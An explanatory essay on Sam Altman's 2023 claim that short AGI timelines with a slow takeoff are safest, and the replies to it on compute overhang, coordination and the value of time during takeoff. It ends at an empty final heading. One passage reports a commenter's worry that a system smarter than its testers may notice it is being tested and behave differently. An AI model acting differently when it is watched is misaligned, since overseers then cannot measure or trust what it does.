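# Sam Altman's claim that short timelines and a slow takeoff are safest, and the replies

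## What Altman claimed in early 2023, and what the terms mean

In early 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued that the safest way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to reach it soon and then move slowly to more powerful systems. OpenAI used "AGI" to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman made the claim in an interview in January, in a post on Twitter (now X) in early February, and in an essay on OpenAI's website on 24 February. Each time he pictured a two-by-two grid and picked one of its quadrants as the safest, which is why the argument is called "the quadrant claim" for short.

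The claim contradicted a common view among people who worry about AI risk, which is that a later AGI is safer because making AI safe takes years of research. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a LessWrong reply to Altman's February post, begins by reporting that nearly everyone its writer had talked to in the AI risk community thought an early AGI was bad. The writer also reports having seen very little serious discussion of whether it was.

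The contrary view predates Altman's claim. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, includes it in a list of reasons people give against slowing down: faster work might make progress smoother, or speeding up now might force progress to be slower later. In 2023 the head of a leading AI company was saying it in public, which was new.

### Timelines, takeoff and compute overhang

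In the AI field, "timelines" means how long it will be until someone builds AGI, so "short timelines" means AGI will come soon. Altman did not give a number of years. When an interviewer asked him in January how far away AGI was, he replied that the question got harder to answer the closer AGI came.

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts months or less. The reason to expect a takeoff is that a sufficiently capable AI could do AI research, and so help build its successor. Altman spoke only of slow and fast takeoffs, but speed is separate from smoothness. In a continuous takeoff, capability rises in small steps; in a discontinuous one, it rises in sudden jumps. A six-year takeoff that consisted of two large jumps separated by a long flat stretch would be slow and discontinuous.

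"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The third term, "compute overhang", means computing power that already exists, or that money can quickly buy, and that a new AI method could use at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running one AGI takes $1 million of hardware at today's prices, and that the hardware a dollar buys doubles in power every two years. If researchers find a way to build AGI today, a company with $1 billion of hardware can run 1,000 copies. If they find the same method in ten years, after five doublings, one copy needs about $31,000 of hardware, and $1 billion of hardware can run 32,000 copies from the first day. In the later case, the world skips the stage at which AGI is scarce and expensive. The example assumes that chips keep improving until the method is found, and some writers use "overhang" in other senses.

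With timelines on one axis and takeoff on the other, the grid looks like this to someone standing in early 2023:

- Short timelines, slow takeoff. A company builds the first AGI in 2028, in a data center that costs billions. Each stronger successor needs a larger data center and a year or more of engineering, and systems far beyond human ability arrive in the late 2030s.
- Short timelines, fast takeoff. The company builds its AGI in the spring of 2028 and sets it to work on its own training code. By autumn it has a system whose work no human can follow.
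- Long timelines, slow takeoff. AGI arrives in 2060, after decades of safety research, and the climb from there takes another ten years.
- Long timelines, fast takeoff. In 2060 a small research group finds the missing idea at a time when ordinary offices already hold the hardware to exploit it. The group's system goes far past human level within weeks.

Few people would object to ranking a slow takeoff above a fast one. The surprising part of Altman's claim is that he ranks the 2028 slow takeoff above the 2060 one. The takeoff lasts ten years in both, but people in the 2060 version have three more decades to prepare, so anyone who prefers the 2028 version needs to explain why.

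### The interview, the post and the essay

Altman first made the claim in January 2023, when Connie Loizos interviewed him for StrictlyVC, a venture-capital newsletter, about six weeks after the release of ChatGPT. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, she asks how far away AGI is, and he answers that its arrival will be "much blurrier" and more gradual than people think. He then asks her to imagine a two-by-two matrix of timelines and takeoff speeds. He calls short timelines with a slow takeoff "the world I think we're heading to and the safest world", and says it is also the one he most hopes for. He gives no reason in the interview for calling it the safest.

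That answer combines a forecast, a judgment about safety and a wish. These can differ, since a person might expect AGI soon and wish it were further off. Altman expected short timelines and a slow takeoff, thought that combination was the safest, and hoped for it.

Altman hinted at his reasons elsewhere in the interview. He argued that the responsible way to release AI is very gradually, so that institutions and policymakers get used to it early, "rather than drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once." This supports gradual release more than it supports building AGI soon, since a developer can release products step by step in any decade. Another remark is more relevant to timing. Altman said that research on making AI more capable and research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, are "almost the same thing", because progress on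 one had so far brought progress on the other. If he is right, delaying more capable models would help safety less than it seems.

Altman told the audience that the bad case is "lights out for all of us". Fortune put that line in the headline of its 26 January report on the interview, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023). In the short term, Altman worried more about accidental misuse than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil".

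Altman's February post complimented an opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research. Time's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* says he has spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could, and likely will, kill all of humanity. Altman credited him with having "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and suggested that this work might one day earn him a Nobel Peace Prize, according to a Bloomberg newsletter available as Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), which quotes the post. Altman also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*.

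The Bloomberg writer thought the post might be trolling, because in it Altman, the head of OpenAI, thanked Yudkowsky for hastening a catastrophe he had tried to prevent. Yudkowsky said he could not know whether it was trolling, and Altman declined to comment. Sincere or not, the compliment follows from the quadrant claim, which Altman restated along with it. If AGI is safer when it arrives early, then a person who brought it nearer did the world a service, whatever he intended.

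The reasons came three weeks later, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which lists Altman as its author. He had circulated a draft, and *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* sets one reader's objections to the draft beside the final wording. The key sentence in OpenAI's post begins with "Many of us think" and calls short timelines and slow takeoff speeds the safest quadrant. In January Altman had spoken only for himself. "Many of us" includes other people but does not make the view OpenAI's official position, and Altman does not say who the others are or how many at OpenAI disagreed.

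Although the sentence later became famous, OpenAI's own page puts it in a note, attached to the remark that society and AI developers "have to figure out how to get it right". Many readers read the essay in forum copies that print the sentence in the main text. Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a copy saved in March 2026, shows a notice from October 2025 that the post's account of OpenAI's corporate structure is out of date. OpenAI added no such notice about Altman's statements on timelines or takeoff.

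Altman repeated the claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023. He called a slow takeoff with short timelines the most likely good world and said that OpenAI weighted its decisions toward that world. He also said that he was very afraid of fast takeoffs and thought a slow one would be harder to get if timelines were longer.

### The three premises

The February sentence contains an argument with three premises.

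One is that shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination", that is, to agreements among developers, or between developers and governments, about how fast to go. Altman does not explain why in that sentence, but he says elsewhere in the note that building AGI seems to require huge amounts of compute, so the world will know who is working on it. That may be part of the reason, since developers are easier to bring into an agreement when everyone can identify them.

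Another of Altman's premises is that shorter timelines are more likely to lead to a slower takeoff because there is "less of a compute overhang". The example of the 1,000 and the 32,000 copies illustrates this reasoning. If an AGI still strains the world's supply of computing power when it arrives, it cannot multiply or grow overnight, because its developers must first buy or build more machines.

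The remaining premise is that a slower takeoff gives people more time to work out "empirically how to solve the safety problem and how to adapt". "Empirically" here refers to experiments on real systems that are nearly as powerful as the dangerous ones, and Altman doubts how much anyone can settle before such systems exist. He writes in the main text, "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." "Adapt" refers to society more widely. Altman argues that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and harms, the economy adjust, and governments put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low".

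The premise about experiment and adaptation explains why a slow takeoff is better than a fast one, but not when AGI should arrive. The overhang premise is that building AGI early will probably make the takeoff slower. Only the coordination premise gives an early AGI an advantage that does not depend on a slower takeoff. So if we compare AGI in 2028 with AGI in 2060, and assume a slow takeoff in both cases, only the coordination premise favors 2028. The overhang premise helps Altman only if the question is which date makes a slow takeoff more likely. He does not separate the two questions, and he words his claim as a judgment under uncertainty ("seem", "more likely").

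Altman also qualified the picture of a slow takeoff in the same essay. He wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even if the transition began slowly, he expected it to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". He therefore thought it would probably be important for AGI developers to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". He wrote that society might need a slowdown to adapt, even if the technical problem of alignment did not require one. The most advanced developers, he added, might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used to create new models. He also said OpenAI would significantly change its plans for releasing models continuously if harms such as "accelerating an unsafe race" outweighed the benefits.

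These passages show that Altman expected the last stretch of the takeoff, where the systems are most powerful, to be quick even with an early start, unless the developers held back together. His claim therefore depends much more on coordination than the single phrase about it in the February sentence suggests.

### When does takeoff begin?

Altman measured takeoff "from the initial AGI to more powerful successor systems". He admitted in the January interview that people would have "hugely different opinions" about when to declare that AGI had been reached, which makes it hard to say afterwards whether the takeoff was slow.

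Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher whom Altman thanked for reviewing a draft of the February essay, had proposed a test for slow takeoff in 2018 that avoids the word AGI. A takeoff is slow, by this test, if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. At 3 percent, a more familiar figure for world growth, doubling takes about 23 years. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the fastest economic expansion in history. It is slow only in the sense that a stage of very rapid growth comes before the explosive one.

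The same events can be a slow takeoff under one definition and a fast one under the other. Suppose AI systems well short of AGI push world growth to 20 percent a year for four years. A company then builds the first AGI, and two months later it has a system far beyond any human. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling came first, but a fast one by Altman's definition, because it took two months. Now suppose a company builds AGI and improves it gradually over six years, while regulation and caution keep it out of most of the economy. The barriers then fall, and output doubles in a year. This takeoff is slow by Altman's definition and fast by Christiano's.

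What follows from Altman's claim also depends on when the takeoff starts. *Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agreed with him that short timelines and a slow takeoff are the safest combination, but argued that the takeoff had already begun, with language models good enough for useful experiments on deception. On that view, the early start has already happened and what remains is to keep the takeoff slow. The writer said that, given the choice, they would slow down progress in AI capabilities right away.

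## The case that reaching AGI sooner makes the takeoff slower and safer

Altman gave his reasons in one sentence. Hadshar and Lintz (2023) later tried to build a full argument from it in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, aiming for a version that Altman could recognize as his own view. They were outsiders with no contact with OpenAI's leadership, and they filled many of the gaps themselves. Neither fully accepted the conclusion, but they found the case stronger than they had expected.

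Hadshar and Lintz's version of the argument has four steps: a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one; such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon; time during takeoff is worth more than time before it; and humanity can get through such a takeoff safely. Altman usually spoke only of a "slow" takeoff. They added "continuous" because it strengthened the case and they thought he probably meant it.

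### Why slow and continuous is safer

Altman valued a slow takeoff because it gives people time to experiment and adapt. It would also give developers and governments time to coordinate once the danger is obvious. Sudden jumps are a separate hazard, because safety methods that worked on one system may not work on a much more capable one. Hadshar and Lintz expect developers to use each generation of models to help align the next, for example GPT-5 to align GPT-6, and this is more likely to work if the two are close in ability. They therefore prefer a continuous takeoff, even if it is fairly quick.

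They concede that a slow takeoff has the drawback of giving more developers time to reach powerful models. A commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* thought this drawback was large, arguing that a slow takeoff gives competitors longer to push one another into releasing unsafe models, and that short timelines leave the technical problem of alignment unsolved. The commenter tentatively concluded that long timelines with a fast takeoff were safest, which is the opposite of Altman's position on both timelines and takeoff. Another commenter replied that a slow takeoff would also produce warning shots, incidents that show the danger clearly, and that these could lead to better regulation and less pressure to rush.

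### Why an early start might slow the takeoff

Hadshar and Lintz concede that long timelines look safer than short ones if the takeoff would be equally slow with either. So the whole case depends on the claim that short timelines make the takeoff slower.

Altman had listed coordination as an advantage of short timelines in its own right. Hadshar and Lintz make it a cause of a slower takeoff, since developers who coordinate can agree to move through it more slowly. They give four reasons why coordination looked easier in 2023 than it would later:

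- Only a handful of companies were at the frontier. The number could grow as the profits rose, as entry became cheaper, as others caught up, or as staff left to found rivals.
- All of those companies were Western. Agreement between Western and Chinese developers would be harder, for cultural reasons and because of national security.
- Most of them acknowledged the risks of AI and supported safety work, so they may have been unusually cautious compared with the companies that would come later.
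- Developers were easy to identify by the compute they needed, as Altman had noted. Over a long enough period, that might stop being true.

The argument from caution could also favor reaching AGI later, since, as Hadshar and Lintz note, later developers might be more careful if understanding of AI risk spreads. The argument about China depends on how far away AGI would otherwise be. One commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* thought it important if the answer was 30 years, and much less so if it was 10. Whether coordination proved easy depends on what the companies did after 2023.

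The other link between short timelines and a slow takeoff is compute overhang. Hadshar and Lintz say only that it is plausible that the overhang was low in 2023 compared with later. Compute could jump because of a new chip technology or a sudden inflow of capital. Regulation could have the same effect, since chips would keep improving during a ban on large training runs. They add that the overhang might not grow if race dynamics intensify.

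*Are short timelines actually bad?* adds that data and better model designs accumulate alongside cheaper computing. The longer companies wait to spend enormous sums, the more of all three they can exploit when they do. The writer therefore thinks that shortening timelines in 2015 may have slowed the takeoff. One commenter accepted the reasoning but pointed out that it favors faster progress only when greater spending is the cause. Someone who agrees with it can still want AI companies to publish less of their research.

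A commenter on *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* illustrated the overhang with an alternative history. The research paper behind today's language models appeared in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-4 six years later. The commenter suggested that if the paper had come out in 2032, developers with 2030s hardware might have had GPT-8 by 2035.

Critics replied that "overhang" has two meanings and that no company can choose a takeoff speed. One reader of the Hadshar and Lintz post answered the second point with an expected-value calculation. The reader assumed two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology permits a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 1 percent if companies hold back and zero if they accelerate. In the other, overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is only tricky, so the chance is 5 percent if companies hold back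 and 50 percent if they accelerate. On average, acceleration gives a 25 percent chance of survival and restraint gives 3 percent. The numbers are guesses, and nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed rise from 5 to 50 percent, which is the point in dispute.

### Trading early years for late ones

Even if an early start slows the takeoff, the years lost before takeoff might be worth more than the years gained during it, so Hadshar and Lintz's case depends on their claim that time during takeoff is more valuable. They argue that a developer with a lead might do well to use up the available overhang deliberately, accepting shorter timelines in exchange for smoother progress and a longer takeoff. They think this is most likely to be worthwhile if it shortens timelines only moderately or lengthens the takeoff a lot.

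Paul Christiano, who devised the economic test for slow takeoff, thought it very plausible that making AI look one year more advanced now would bring the end point forward by only half a year. He wrote this in the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post that argued against his position. Better AI attracts money and people, but progress also depends on building chips, scaling up investment, training researchers and turning models into products, which take time regardless.

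Suppose that AI would reach some intermediate level at the start of 2025 and become capable of causing a catastrophe at the start of 2035. A push now brings the intermediate level forward by a year, to 2024, but brings the dangerous systems forward by only half a year, to mid-2034. People lose one year before the intermediate level, while the period between the two levels grows from ten years to ten and a half. If a year in that later period is worth twice as much as a year before it, the half-year gained exactly offsets the year lost.

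More generally, let *r* be the number of late years regained for each early year lost, and let *w* be the value of a late year measured in early years. Losing an early year costs 1 and brings back *r* × *w*, so the trade pays only if

*r* × *w* > 1.

If *r* is one half, a *w* of 3 gives a gain worth half an early year, and a *w* of 1.5 gives a loss worth a quarter of an early year.

Christiano also applied the calculation to the past. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010. He guessed that AI would then have reached its early-2023 level in about 2018, only five years sooner than it did, so people would have had eight years between GPT-3 and that level instead of three.

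He thought faster progress probably did more good than harm until about GPT-3, and more harm than good after that. He was unsure of the turning point and called it "fairly likely" that he would later change his mind, because good safety work might turn out to have begun only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly. In that case, even the acceleration of 2023 might have helped. But if catastrophically dangerous AI was very close, further acceleration could be seriously harmful.

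*Are short timelines actually bad?*, which also favored slower progress in early 2023, made a similar distinction between past and present. Its author would probably not go back and prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind, and was unsure about stopping progress completely for five years. So two of the people most sympathetic to the reasoning behind Altman's claim did not think it justified going faster when he made the claim.

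### How much time does an early push give back?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues against speeding up AI progress to reduce an overhang. Conjecture argued that anyone who sees more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard speeding up public progress toward AGI as obviously bad. It also argued that closing an overhang necessarily accelerates progress, because getting more out of existing models means discovering new capabilities sooner. It illustrated this with an exponential curve of AI progress, on which a small early rise brings the first "lethal" AGI much closer.

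The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied in the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the "small" rise in the graph equalled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He also disputed that early gains compound. If capability doubles every year and AGI is ten doublings away, a discovery worth one doubling brings AGI one year closer, whether someone makes it today or in year five. Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound, but Shah maintained that compounding doesn't shorten the timeline any further on an exponential curve.

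Shah was right about the curve, but in his version the end comes a full year earlier, so *r* is zero and acceleration is not worthwhile at any value of *w*. Christiano's argument works only if an early advance uses up some of the progress that would otherwise have come later, an effect that an exponential curve leaves out.

The two sides disagreed about this in the case of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture said that users of AI Dungeon, a text game, had found the method years before it became widely known, and that the delay had slowed progress drastically. Once the method was public, developers trained models to use it, and the more impressive results drew investment. Christiano thought the delay had almost no effect on timelines. He said that researchers inside AI companies had often discussed the idea, and that it caught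 on when models became capable enough to benefit. He argued that it is particularly bad for progress to be waiting on such obvious methods, because developers will quickly make up the lost progress later. Conjecture answered that scaling up large language models was itself a historical accident. If so, a push toward it could speed up progress that might otherwise have taken a different and safer route.

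An AI Impacts researcher contributed preliminary, unpublished data to the discussion after comparing two simple models of technological progress. In one, progress follows an underlying trend that depends only on time, and new systems land somewhat above or below it. A system far ahead of the trend does not bring AGI closer, because the trend catches up, so *r* is 1. In the other model, advances of random size arrive at random times. A large advance brings every later milestone permanently closer, so *r* is 0.

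In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. This fits the model with random advances and counts against Christiano's view. But the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the team had not done rigorous statistics. Most of the data also came from technologies that were still growing exponentially, so it cannot show what happens once a field starts to run out of easy discoveries. The researcher thought progress really works more like that, and the researcher's best guess was still that Christiano was right.

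The only other estimate of *r* in these exchanges comes from a commenter on the Hadshar and Lintz post, who also arrived at one half. A pause in AI development stops algorithmic progress while hardware keeps improving. If algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to progress, a six-month pause now would mean losing three months later.

Conjecture also wanted a higher standard of proof for any argument in favor of acceleration, because people who advance AI capabilities gain money and prestige. This makes plausible reasons for doing so easy to find, and a single group can act on them without anyone else's consent. Shah replied that alignment researchers had put far more effort into arguments for caution, and that he had not felt such incentives in his own jobs. His reply concerns safety researchers. Conjecture's warning applies much more directly to Altman, who ran a company that stood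 to profit from reaching AGI early.

The disagreement about what to do in 2023 was smaller than the post's tone suggests. Conjecture agreed that faster progress had once helped and had since become harmful, but placed the turning point at about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, instead of GPT-3. Christiano thought OpenAI was "probably net bad for existential safety", though he did not think this was obvious.

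### How much is a late year worth?

Hadshar and Lintz value time late in AI development more than earlier time, largely for the same reasons as Altman. Late time allows experiments on very powerful systems and lets governments and the public adapt. They add that governments tend to react to new technology, so the most useful time for drafting rules comes after very powerful systems are in use.

The comments on *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* add that early alignment research may focus on the wrong kind of AI system. In 2013 nobody could have predicted that the most powerful AI systems ten years later would be language models. If the path to AGI changes that unpredictably again, most of the useful alignment work will happen in the last few years before AGI, whether it is five years away or fifteen.

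Against this, *Are short timelines actually bad?* lists safety work that does not need powerful systems. Interpretability research, for example, had made progress on models small enough to run on a laptop. Such work takes years because it builds on earlier results, and adding people at the end would not change that. The number of technical safety researchers was also growing by an estimated 28 percent a year, so a delay would mean more people working on safety by the time AGI arrived.

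Nobody has measured *w*, and guesses at it vary widely. One commenter on the Hadshar and Lintz post thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to catastrophe, but that the average difference was smaller. If *r* is one half, a *w* of 10 would mean that acceleration gains the equivalent of five early years for each one lost.

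The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, modeled how the value of time might change between the period before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between its creation and its full deployment. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the actual system, because they can test it and use it to help with the safety work. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, close to the pre-AGI rate for several years, and then very slow. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to hurry toward AGI and then pause.

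This supports a high *w*, but only for a short time. If a takeoff would already last two years, another six months would fall in a period when safety research goes no faster than it did before AGI. For that research, *w* would be about 1, and at Christiano's *r* the trade would be a net loss.

Bostrom's reason for hurrying is also different from Altman's. He counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die of disease or old age while waiting for medicine that a superintelligent AI might provide. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he would not endorse that standpoint, all things considered. In his model, the extra time after AGI comes from a decision to pause, and starting early does not slow the takeoff. He warns that a badly run pause could create an overhang.

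Someone can believe that time late in AI development is especially valuable without wanting to speed up now. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* argues that because late time is more valuable, leading developers should preserve their lead over rivals so they can use it to slow down later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) warns that a pause before the critical period may add no time within it, or may even shorten it, and favors measures for slowing down that developers can tighten as the danger grows.

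In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and more capable models. Safety research done later may achieve more, but it comes too late to protect against the dangers of earlier models. Gan's model also suggests that spare compute need not speed up the takeoff. If compute quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can follow the path it would have taken a year earlier with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This requires either a rule or the company itself to hold development to the original pace.

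### Getting through the takeoff

The safest of four paths could still be very dangerous, so Hadshar and Lintz also need to show that humanity can survive it. They say they understand this step least well, because it depends mostly on how hard alignment is and neither has technical expertise.

They describe two routes. In one, a test reveals that a model has dangerous capabilities, and the leading developers agree to slow down before anyone releases a more dangerous one. This slowdown has to last long enough either to solve alignment or to arrange a longer slowdown.

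Under one plan, developers use AI systems to do alignment research. The hope is that building a good research assistant is much easier than solving alignment, and that people can check the assistant's work more easily than they could do it themselves. If progress is continuous, each assistant is only slightly more capable than one that has already proved safe. Language models may also be easier to align than the game-playing systems that once seemed the most likely path to AGI, because they learn a lot about human values from their training data.

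One commenter doubted that checking would stay easy. Once a system is more intelligent than the people testing it, they may not know how to measure its abilities, and it may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) supports using AI for alignment research but points out that the amount of time still matters, even if AI systems do most or all of the work. Automated researchers would help most in a takeoff that was already slow, or that developers could slow down.

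## Objections to the two-by-two grid and to the overhang argument

A commenter on the Hadshar and Lintz post objected to the grid because a company cannot choose a slow takeoff in advance, though it can try to slow one that is under way. The commenter wrote that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that all OpenAI can really do is bring AGI somewhat closer. Hadshar and Lintz agreed that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff.

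The grid ranks outcomes, but a company can't choose an outcome directly. If it hurries, it gets short timelines but not necessarily a slow takeoff, so hurrying could be the wrong choice even if short and slow is the safest quadrant, as Altman claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity's chance of survival is 80 percent with short timelines and a slow takeoff, 70 percent with long timelines and a slow takeoff, 40 percent with long and fast, and 10 percent with short and fast. If slow and fast takeoffs are equally likely whenever AGI comes, hurrying gives an average chance of 45 percent and waiting gives 55 percent. With these numbers, hurrying is the better choice only if it raises the probability of a slow takeoff from 50 percent to more than 64 percent.

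The reader who defended acceleration with an expected-value calculation was answering this objection, and did compare actions. With the reader's guesses at the odds, acceleration gives the better chance of survival unless the world where alignment is hard and a fast takeoff is possible is about 98 percent likely. That wide margin depends on the assumption that restraint achieves almost nothing in either world. If restraint gave a 20 percent chance of survival in the hard world instead of 1 percent, and acceleration gave 20 percent in the other world instead of 50, then with both worlds equally likely restraint would come out ahead, by 12.5 percent to 10. The method is reasonable, but the answer depends on how much an early start reduces the overhang.

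### What "less of a compute overhang" could mean

Readers of Altman's essay disagreed about whether an early AGI would come with a smaller or larger overhang. One pointed out that companies in 2023 could still greatly increase the compute they used. If AGI came within a few years, it would arrive before they had reached the limit, and its developers could then add much more compute. The overhang in this sense is how much more developers could still spend on compute, and it is larger when timelines are short.

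Another reader took Altman to mean the overhang that builds up during a delay, as chips get cheaper. A commenter in a 2024 LessWrong debate gave an example in which investors lose interest in AI for 20 years while the price of computing halves every two and a half years. After eight halvings, computing is 256 times cheaper, and hardware that once cost $7 trillion costs about $27 billion. One large company could then buy hardware that the whole industry could not afford before.

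Altman's premise requires the second meaning, and it also requires that the overhang from delay be larger than the room for spending that an early AGI leaves. But the size of that overhang depends on what researchers do during the delay. The reader who had raised the spending point noted that AGI could take ten years because researchers work on it for that long, or because they stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Little unused computing power builds up if they keep working, since they can use each generation of chips as it appears, but a great deal builds up if they stop and restart. The overhang is therefore a good argument against pausing AI research while chipmakers remain free to continue, but a much weaker argument for going faster.

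An overhang could also build up during continuous research if AGI depends on one large insight that comes late. The example of the 32,000 copies assumes something like this. But the same reader had the impression that many people in the field were fairly confident algorithms would not improve in such jumps. Altman said in January 2023 that AGI would arrive gradually, which fits poorly with a late insight that suddenly puts idle hardware to use.

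Hardware doesn't have to keep improving during a pause, either. A commenter on the Hadshar and Lintz post noted that chip production depends on a fragile supply chain spread over several countries, so a few participants could slow it for everyone. The commenter thought chip factories would be much easier to coordinate than software.

Companies still had plenty of room to add compute in late 2026. Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. If additions had always grown at that rate and continued to do so, the next year's chips would provide about one and a half times as much computing power as all the chips installed before them. An AGI built now would therefore arrive while computing capacity was still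 growing steeply. In Altman's favor, a takeoff that lasts only weeks could not use chips that factories have yet to make.

A third sense of "overhang" concerns algorithms. The first AGI will probably be inefficient, and the overhang is the gap between the compute it needs and the compute a better design would need. The reader who proposed this definition thought it was clear that short timelines mean less of this overhang too, but the opposite seems at least as likely. An AGI built early, with crude methods, would have more improvements left to find, and each would let existing chips do more.

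Algorithmic improvements, more than hardware, have dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that makes the Claude models. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. In the 2024 debate, one commenter warned that a ten-year cap on training runs at that size would let a rogue developer leap ahead of others. Such a cap would not have prevented those Claude models, so developers under a cap might keep advancing through better algorithms.

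This weakens the link between scarce hardware and a slow takeoff, because a developer that finds a better algorithm does not have to wait for a new data center. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of it could also slow the search for better algorithms.

### Why sooner does not always mean slower

The 2024 debate was about Altman's plans to expand chip production. One participant defended them by arguing that leaving any technology undeveloped creates an overhang for AGI to exploit. By that argument, advancing every technology would make the takeoff safer. Another participant responded with two thought experiments.

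In one scenario, all the technical, economic and intellectual progress of the next century happens overnight. People wake up with the knowledge and hardware to build extremely powerful AGI, and the takeoff lasts a day. Making AGI come sooner has made this takeoff as fast as it could be.

In the other case, everyone falls asleep for 20 years, then wakes in 2044 and carries on from the same point. AGI comes 20 years later than it would have, but the takeoff is just as fast or slow, because nothing accumulates during the sleep. (If the takeoff had already begun, the sleep would make it longer.) Unlike in the 20 years of falling chip prices, the chipmakers are asleep too, so chips don't get cheaper.

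Takeoff speed therefore depends on which inputs to AI progress advance and which don't, rather than on the date of AGI itself. Anyone who says that hurrying will slow the takeoff has to name a bottleneck that will delay dangerous AI for a long time even after everything else is ready. The sensible policy is then to advance everything except that bottleneck. For people who expect AGI to come from larger versions of current methods, the obvious candidate is the supply of chips, so they should especially avoid relieving that shortage. The participant who had defended pushing every technology forward conceded that he may have "got carried away" with the idea.

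Short timelines and slow takeoffs might still tend to occur together, but for a reason that doesn't support hurrying. A commenter on the Hadshar and Lintz post pointed out that weaker AI tools speed up AI research. In a slow takeoff, people have such tools for years, so powerful AI comes sooner than it would if nobody used any AI until someone built a superintelligent system. The slow takeoff causes the short timeline, so someone who speeds up AI by other means cannot expect a slow takeoff as a result.

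Evidence for short timelines could also be evidence for a fast takeoff. If AI research turns out to be easy to automate, AGI will come soon and its successors will follow quickly.

### Sharp changes and longer races

Altman also proposed smoothing the transition by releasing gradually more powerful systems. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the alignment group that Yudkowsky co-founded, read a draft of Altman's piece and published his comments. He did not think releasing weak systems would smooth out the sharp change he expected, because he thought that change had almost nothing to do with how a company releases its products. He also said the policy looked like a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable.

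Altman wrote in his draft that releasing less powerful versions of AGI would "avoid" a situation in which humanity has one chance to get it right. Soares objected that these releases would not help with the one-chance problems he foresaw. Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize" in the published essay. Soares's general impression was that Altman had adjusted his wording to allow for more views, including some of Soares's own, without changing his mind on the important disagreements.

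Soares stated his expectation of a sharp change in these comments without arguing for it, so they will not persuade someone who expects gradual progress. His other main objection does not depend on a sharp change. Altman had written that safety and capability often have to advance together. Soares agreed that they are often connected, but thought capabilities were far ahead. If capabilities stopped advancing, he wrote, researchers would still have many years' worth of alignment work on existing models, such as finding out how they work inside. If that is right, safety research in 2023 was not limited by a lack of more capable models, and Altman's case for reaching them soon is much weaker.

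A slow takeoff may also be less desirable than Altman assumed. In the discussion of *Are short timelines actually bad?*, the commenter who ranked long timelines with a fast takeoff as safest accepted that shorter timelines lead to slower takeoffs and also reduce the risk of misuse. But for someone who fears a longer race between companies more than a fast takeoff, the overhang premise is a reason to want AGI later.

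The commenter did not expect the benefit of warning shots from a slow takeoff to outweigh the harm of longer competition, but was not confident and gave no reasons. The commenter thought American companies were then several years ahead of China and much closer to one another, which made a race between companies the more immediate danger. The commenter also agreed with a reply that it matters which part of the takeoff is slow, since "slow takeoff" can mean extra time just before the most dangerous systems or extra time much earlier.

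### How Altman's forecast changed

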